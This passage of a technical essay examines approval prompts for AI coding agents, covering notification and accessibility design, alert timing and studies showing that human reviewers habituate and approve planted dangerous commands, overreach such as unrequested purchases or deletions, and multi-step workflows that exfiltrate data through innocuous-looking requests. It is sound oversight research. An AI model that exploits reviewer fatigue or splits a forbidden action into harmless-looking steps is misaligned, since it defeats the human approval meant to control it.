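Some notifications let the user answer without opening the session. A Cursor user reports in *Accept/Reject buttons won't work from Windows Action Center* that both buttons did nothing in version 3.1.14, so the agent kept waiting. Had "Accept" worked, the user could have approved C without opening the window that shows the details. A notification would be safer if it offered "Reject" and "Open", and if opening the session put the cursor in the message box. VS Code's notifications for finished responses already put the cursor there, according to Microsoft's *September 2025 (version 1.105)* (2025).

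### Prompts for people who use a screen reader

A screen reader turns text into speech or braille, so boxes, colours and a moving highlight may convey nothing, and a prompt that the harness keeps redrawing can be hard to follow. Claude Code has had a separate mode for screen readers since version 2.1.181. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with a screen reader* describes several changes to approval prompts:

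- The text "Permission Required:" introduces the prompt, and the user can search for it later.
- The answers become a numbered list. The user types a number and presses Enter, and a number outside the list produces an error and another chance.
- The terminal bell rings when the prompt appears.

The numbered list would also help other users, because a single stray key can't complete an answer. A bell at every prompt may annoy someone who can see the screen, but without it a person using a screen reader would have to keep checking the transcript.

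Screen reader mode doesn't turn on automatically when a screen reader is running. The bell may also be silent, since some terminals keep their alert sound off by default, according to Anthropic. In Apple's Terminal, Claude Code's setup command turns the audible bell off unless screen reader mode is on. Someone who ran the command before turning the mode on has to turn the bell back on in the terminal's settings.

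VS Code can play a sound and make an announcement when a chat needs the user. According to vsconfig's *ChatUserActionRequired*, the announcement includes the required action and how to take it, which is more useful than a beep. That site lists the sound as off by default, but Microsoft's code change *swap in new chat user action required sound* set it to play automatically when a screen reader is attached. A pull request in Microsoft's repository proposed a command, Alt+A, that would announce whether a confirmation is waiting. Every harness could use a similar command, because a user who missed the first announcement needs a way to check.

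### When people pay attention to an interruption

Most research on interruptions is about how they harm the task the user was already doing. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) studied how well people deal with the interrupting message. They scanned participants' brains while security messages appeared during another task. According to The Register (2016), a region involved in memory was significantly more active when the message came at a moment of low engagement. This suggests that participants processed the message more fully.

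BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* describes a test of the timing of a security message in a web browser. When the message appeared while people were transferring a confirmation code, 87% disregarded it, compared with 79% during a video and 74% as they were closing a page. People paid the most attention after a video, while waiting for a page to load, or after interacting with a website.

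*Effects of Intelligent Notification Management on Users and Their Tasks* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2008) tested a system that held each notification until a break between subtasks, which it detected using statistical models of the user's activity. Users were less frustrated than with immediate delivery, and they reacted faster once a notification appeared. The best kind of break depended on how relevant the notification was to the user's work.

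These percentages don't predict how many approval prompts people will miss. A browser user can ignore a security message and carry on, while an agent that needs approval stays stopped until somebody answers. But people probably also read approval prompts less carefully when the prompts interrupt something else, and for C, a hasty approval is worse than a late one.

Jenkins and colleagues suggested delaying messages about updates, backups and malware scans, but not warnings about insecure connections, which need immediate attention. An approval prompt is closer to the first group, because the harness holds the call and a delay usually just makes the task take longer. Prompts with a deadline are the exception. Claude Code refuses a critical removal command if its prompt goes unanswered for two minutes, so an alert that waited for a break in the user's work would often arrive too late.

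Newer studies of programmers support this. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) reviews several of them. In a study with 65 participants, 90% preferred an assistant that took account of what the programmer was doing, against 47% for one that was always present. Another system delayed its code suggestions, and the share programmers accepted rose from 4.9% to 18.6% over two months. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study of developers doing their normal work, also found that their response depended on when the assistant stepped in.

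These assistants, however, offered help that programmers could ignore, and no agent was waiting for an answer. A higher acceptance rate is a good result for code suggestions, but for approval prompts it could just mean that people were agreeing more readily, including to the wrong actions.

An editor has some of the information needed to hold a prompt until a break in the user's work, since it can detect that the user has just saved a file, made a commit or finished a test run. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a system that withholds suggestions during rapid typing, frequent corrections or a high error load. A terminal agent can usually detect only its own window's focus and keystrokes, so it can't detect whether a user in another window is debugging or reading the news.

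### Three sessions that each need an answer

Suppose a developer is fixing a bug by hand while three agents work on separate tasks. The first agent shows an approval prompt after 5 minutes, the second after 20 and the third after 35. Each prompt takes one minute to answer. The developer reaches a natural break after 25 minutes and finishes the fix after 50.

After an interruption, the developer also needs time to get back into the work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity* cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security tasks. The table uses an assumed recovery time of ten minutes for each interruption in the middle of the work and zero for each one at a break.

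| Alerts | Answers given at minute | Total time agents spend waiting | Developer's time, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the developer looks only after finishing | 51, 52, 53 | 96 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Immediate | 6, 21, 36 | 3 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Held until the next break | 26, 27, 51 | 44 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Held until the next break, for at most ten minutes | 16, 26, 46 | 28 minutes | 23 minutes |

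Holding alerts until a break saves 52 minutes of waiting and takes no extra developer time. Immediate alerts save another 41 minutes of waiting but take 30 minutes of the developer's time, which isn't worthwhile unless the agents' work is urgent. The ten-minute limit is even worse, since it saves 16 minutes of waiting but takes 20 minutes of the developer's time.

The result depends heavily on the recovery time. Ten minutes seems long for a glance at `npm test`. If recovery took only one minute, the developer would lose six minutes in total with immediate alerts, which would clearly be the best option. Recovery is more likely to take ten minutes after approving C, because approving it properly means thinking about a different problem.

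Having no alerts can also be disruptive, because a developer who doesn't trust the harness to alert them will keep checking the terminals. The same review cites a study of 17 developers and 4,910 tasks, which found that self-interruptions can be more disruptive than external ones.

When several prompts are waiting, the order in which the developer answers them affects how long the agents wait. If one prompt needs five minutes of checking and two others need 15 seconds each, answering the long one first makes the agents wait 15.75 minutes in total. Answering it last reduces the total to 6.25 minutes and lets the developer examine it without keeping two other agents waiting. To choose an order, the developer needs one screen that shows every question.

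Claude Code has a screen called agent view, which Anthropic labels a research preview. It lists background sessions and groups those that need input near the top. The terminal's tab title shows how many are waiting, as in "2 awaiting input · claude agents". Selecting a session and pressing Space shows its question and how long it has been waiting. Sessions open in other terminals don't appear until the user moves them to the background, so the count can be too low.

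The user can reply to an ordinary question from this list, but has to open the session to answer an approval prompt. A message typed in the list waits in a queue and doesn't answer the prompt. This restriction is sensible because a one-line summary isn't enough to judge a command by. But a user who types "no, keep the branch" might think they have refused C, so the list should make clear that the prompt is still open.

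In ordinary sessions, Claude Code also shows the number of waiting background sessions at the bottom of the screen. Screen reader mode hides this count, though its users have the most trouble checking several sessions by eye. If Claude Code spoke the count on request, they would have the same information.

Some terminals can show the state of each session. Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code has reported an interactive session's state (working, waiting or done) to any terminal that supports the Program Status Protocol. It doesn't report background sessions this way, so the user still needs agent view for those.

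### Taking focus or leaving a quiet alert

The surest way to get a prompt noticed is to bring its window to the front and give it keyboard focus. Some terminals can do part of this; xterm, for example, has an optional mode that raises its window when the bell rings. But a prompt that takes focus also receives whatever the user is typing, so people can approve commands by accident. It also interrupts another task, and Jenkins and colleagues found that people pay less attention to a message that arrives mid-task.

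A quiet alert has the opposite weakness. The user can finish a thought before answering, but may miss a changed title or a coloured dot entirely. Since the harness is holding the call, missing the alert for a while is usually the cheaper mistake, and a harness can reduce its cost by making the alert gradually harder to miss. For C, it could do this:

| When | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Shows the prompt without taking focus from a draft, and adds "1 waiting" to the tab title |
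| After six seconds without typing, or at once if the window isn't focused | Sends one silent desktop notification that names the project and the action |
| After ten minutes | Sends a sound or phone alert, if the user has chosen one |
| When the user returns to the window | Restarts the short delay before the approval key works |
| When somebody answers or cancels | Removes the notification and corrects the title |

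The ten minutes should be adjustable, since a user who has gone home needs a different limit from one who is fixing a bug. Prompts with a short deadline should skip the gradual steps and use the loudest alert immediately. If several sessions are waiting, one notification with a count is better than one per session, because users soon start to ignore frequent alerts.

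## Testing whether people's answers stop the wrong actions

A user who notices the prompt for call C in time can still approve it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The company attributes this to habit, writing that the more approvals users see, "the less attention they pay to each". An acceptance rate can't establish that explanation, though it may well be true.

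### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Suppose two people each answer 1,000 prompts, and ten of the prompts propose something dangerous.

| | Careful person | Careless person |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions refused | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Harmless actions refused | 61 of 990 | 69 of 990 |
| Acceptance rate | 93% | 93% |

The careless person lets through nine dangerous actions and the careful person one, yet they have the same acceptance rate. When dangerous proposals are this rare, the rate mostly reflects how often the agent proposes something the user wants. A good reviewer should accept nearly everything proposed by an agent with good judgement. Codex's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get bored as a person might, approved 99% of the requests in OpenAI's snapshot.

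The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have become better at predicting what they want. The mix of prompts probably changed too. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and both choices remove later prompts from the total.

To separate carelessness from good proposals, a tester needs some prompts whose right answer is settled before anyone sees them.

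### One planted command per session

Anthropic's August study worked this way, and its paid testers refused only 13.6% of the planted commands. Approving a planted command did no harm, because the software had changed only the text on the screen. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same 1,053 commands. The published counts imply that both the tester and auto mode caught 137, auto mode alone caught 800, the tester alone caught six, and 110 got past both. Requiring both approvals for every command would have stopped 943, only six more than the 937 that auto mode caught.

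Testers caught about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Habituation, the fading of attention to a repeated signal, would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been answering faster from the start. In its article, Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the command was randomized.

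### Three ways of asking, tested on people outside software

In August 2026, Yan tested whether the design of a permission system affects how much overreach people stop. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet or reading private messages.

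One group answered a prompt for every action. In the second group, a model had allowed eight of the actions in advance and left ten for the participant to decide. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

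| | Prompt for every action | Automatic reviewer plus prompts | Rules written beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that answered every prompt (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automatic reviewer, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The middle column doesn't measure how often a reviewing model misses overreach, because Yan's model sent all seven overreach actions to the participant.

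The rules failed mainly because most of them sent the decision back to a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, or 81%. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The clearest case is private information, where 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" even though "never" would have blocked only overreach.

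People also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how the assistant should handle eight examples. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" to an example and was later asked to approve the matching action because of their own "ask" rule. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

Yan's data don't show why people with rules approved so much more when a prompt appeared. Part of the difference is selection, since anyone strict enough to write a "never" rule for a category saw no prompts for it. But selection can't explain the lower blocking overall, because the 39.6% already includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already made the important decisions, but the study didn't test that.

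The study was limited because no real money or messages were at stake and participants finished in about 11 minutes on average. Assignment was also only partly random. Yan first assigned people to the three groups by chance, then recruited 19 more for the rules group alone, bringing it to 35. Among the 94 people assigned by chance, the gap between the rules group and the group prompted for every action was 25 points, with an interval of 10 to 40. So the later recruits didn't create the result, although this check includes only 16 people from the rules group.

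I would put more weight on a different problem, which is who decides what counts as overreach.

Actions counted as overreach if they went beyond the assigned task, but participants may have wanted some of them. In the group that answered every prompt, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them may have welcomed the call. Excluding that action raises the share of overreach this group blocked from 60% to 68%.

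### What developers say and what reviewers do

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners about their own habits. Of these, 107 answered the questions on permissions, which allowed more than one answer.

| Answer | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Skims requests | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
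| Checks write, delete or privilege requests more carefully | 76.6% |
| Checks unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

The 18 interviews that preceded the survey suggest how people become less careful. One practitioner had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar things: "So after that, I stopped caring". Another said that checking closely defeats the purpose of using a faster tool.

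These figures are self-reported. Salerno and colleagues suspect that they underestimate the share of people who have grown less careful. In another part of the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully. The respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through professional contacts and online forums, so people with strong views on agents may be overrepresented.

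*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was nearly the same, 61%, among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents and 43% among those who hadn't, so warning people about the danger may not make them read the prompts. Developers who inspect diffs did report closer review of several risky kinds of action, including destructive commands, perhaps because a diff gives them something definite to check.

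Older research gives reasons to expect people's attention to approval prompts to fade. Salerno and colleagues cite work on security warnings in which repeated exposure reduced attention. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of AI code review, notes that people become less vigilant during long periods of monitoring and respond less to an alarm after repeated false ones. Approval prompts that are nearly always harmless make both effects more likely.

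Records of actual reviews show a similar change. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Over the same period, approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The typical submission stayed about the same size, which makes it less likely that the work had become easier.

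This is better evidence than a survey, but it concerns finished code rather than commands waiting to run. Nobody planted faulty code, so some of the extra approvals may have been justified. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* also found signs of habituation in reviewers' decisions, but not the expected decline in the language of their comments, so a manager who judged care by how thoughtful the comments sounded could have missed the change.

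### A one-minute game with 40,000 plays

A browser game provides far more decisions, but under much stranger conditions. The player has 60 seconds to approve or deny an agent's commands, and a wrong answer freezes the game for a couple of seconds. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, or about ten per play.

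Players missed about a third of the threats on average. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands such as `rm -rf /`, but 35% of commands that reached outside the project, for example to read stored passwords. They missed `npm run analyze` most often, approving it 64.7% of the time even though the log directly above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside address. Call D, `npm test`, has the same weakness, because the command doesn't show what its script will do.

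The game also recorded mistaken refusals. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time. A little over a third of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Some of the others caught every threat by refusing everything.

A builder can learn very little about daily work from the average miss rate, because about 34% of the commands were threats, far more than a developer would meet, and players were told to look for them. The same person could also play repeatedly. According to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, some people sent faked scores straight to the server, claiming to have reviewed 465 commands in a minute. The differences in miss rate between commands are more useful, because players answered every command under the same odd conditions.

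Players who were looking for threats caught about two thirds of them, while Anthropic's testers, who weren't told to look, caught 13.6%. The comparison isn't clean, because the people and commands also differed. Still, a test whose purpose is announced probably measures how well people can spot danger when they try, and approval prompts depend on what people do without that effort.

### Comparing prompt designs

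*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four prompts in an experiment that a builder could adapt. The researchers assigned 20 volunteers to each design, and each volunteer judged 12 proposed actions, six of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user has allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. This last request seems harmless by itself because the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

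| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

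Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last two prompts contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organization. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the organized version, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so Hossain and colleagues describe the advantage as uncertain. Both designs had seven unsafe approvals out of 30 on violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

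This is directly relevant to the pairing of B and C. The line "Your copy: deleted earlier in this session" in the good prompt for C applies the same idea on a small scale, so the user doesn't have to remember B.

The better prompts also take longer to answer and lead to more mistaken refusals. If the rates from the experiment held in the earlier case of 720 prompts, ten of them dangerous, the short description would let through between five and six dangerous actions, and the organized prompt between two and three. But mistaken refusals would rise from 59 to about 101, and answering at the median speed would take 6.6 hours instead of 3.3. Nobody would keep answering for that long, and people who see ten dangerous actions in 720 will behave differently from people who see six in 12, as in the experiment. The added time and mistaken refusals are another reason to save the organized prompt for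 the few actions that most need a person's review.

### A test for call C

Builders can combine these methods in their own trials. The following procedure compares the poor prompt for C, which truncates the command, with the good one.

1. Copy a project and set up a disposable git server as its `origin`. If a participant approves C, the branch disappears from a server that nobody uses.
2. Recruit developers who use agents and give them ordinary coding tasks. Tell them that the study records how they work with an agent, obtain their consent, and explain the planted action afterwards.
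3. Assign each person to one of the two prompts at random.
4. Have the agent propose C once, after the participant has asked it to "clean up old branches". Let chance decide whether this happens early or after 50 other prompts.
5. In the same session, include a legitimate deletion that looks almost the same, for a branch on the server that the participant has asked the agent by name to delete. Vary which of the two comes first.
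6. Record each answer, the time from the prompt's appearance to the answer, and whether the participant scrolled, opened the full view or looked up the branch.
7. At the end, ask what C would have changed. Then show a list of everything that ran and ask which actions the participant didn't want, as Yan did.

It is best to plant only one action per person, since anyone who catches the first will look harder for the next. Other versions can use different dangers, such as a test script that resets a dummy database. The 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected are a good source of realistic cases.

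### How much 12 out of 20 establishes

Suppose 20 people see the good prompt and 12 refuse C. The catch rate is 60%, but another 20 people might give quite a different result. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives the range of underlying rates that fit the data reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.6, n is the number of people, 20, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula becomes (0.696 ± 0.235) / 1.192, which gives a range of 39% to 78% for the share of such deletions the prompt might stop. With 120 refusals from 200 people, the range would narrow to between 53% and 67%.

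Comparing two designs takes more people than most builders expect. If 12 out of 20 people refused with the first prompt and 16 out of 20 with the second, the second would seem 20 points better, but the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 8 points worse to 44 points better. A tester needs about 80 people for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between refusal rates of 60% and 80%.

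The 20 answers also have to come from 20 different people. If five people each saw four planted actions, one careless participant could contribute four misses. With a correlation of 0.5 between one person's answers, those 20 answers would give about as much information as eight independent ones, and the range would widen to 29–85%.

### What can fool each measure

Yan's results show that decision time is a weak measure of care. Average time per prompt, calculated as total time divided by the number of prompts, was about 8 seconds for the group that answered every prompt, 9 for the group with rules and 12 for the group with the automatic reviewer. The fastest group blocked the most overreach. The other two groups had a larger share of difficult questions, so the times aren't strictly comparable, which is another reason not to rank designs by speed. In *Habituation at the Gate*, reviews took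 about 3.5 times as long once reviewers had gained experience, probably because the work sat in a queue, even though the reviewers commented less.

| Measure | What can fool it |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | An agent that proposes mostly good actions, or rules that remove some prompts |
| Catch rate for planted actions | People who refuse everything, suspect a test, or face unusually obvious dangers |
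| Approval rate for legitimate actions | People who approve everything |
| Decision time | An interruption, a queue, or a user who recognizes a routine command at once |
| Inspection | Opening the full view without reading it, or a prompt so complete that nobody needs to open anything |
| Questions afterwards | A lucky guess, or a question that gives away the answer |
| Self-reported care | Poor memory and the wish to seem careful |
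| Feeling of control | Having choices, whether or not they stop anything: Yan's three groups all reported high control |

The catch rate and the approval rate for legitimate actions have to appear together, because rejecting every action gives a perfect catch rate and approving every action gives a perfect approval rate. Very short decision times are still useful evidence. The good prompt for C contains about 60 words, which take roughly 15 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Someone who approves it after one second can't have read it all, but someone who takes 15 seconds may not have read it either.
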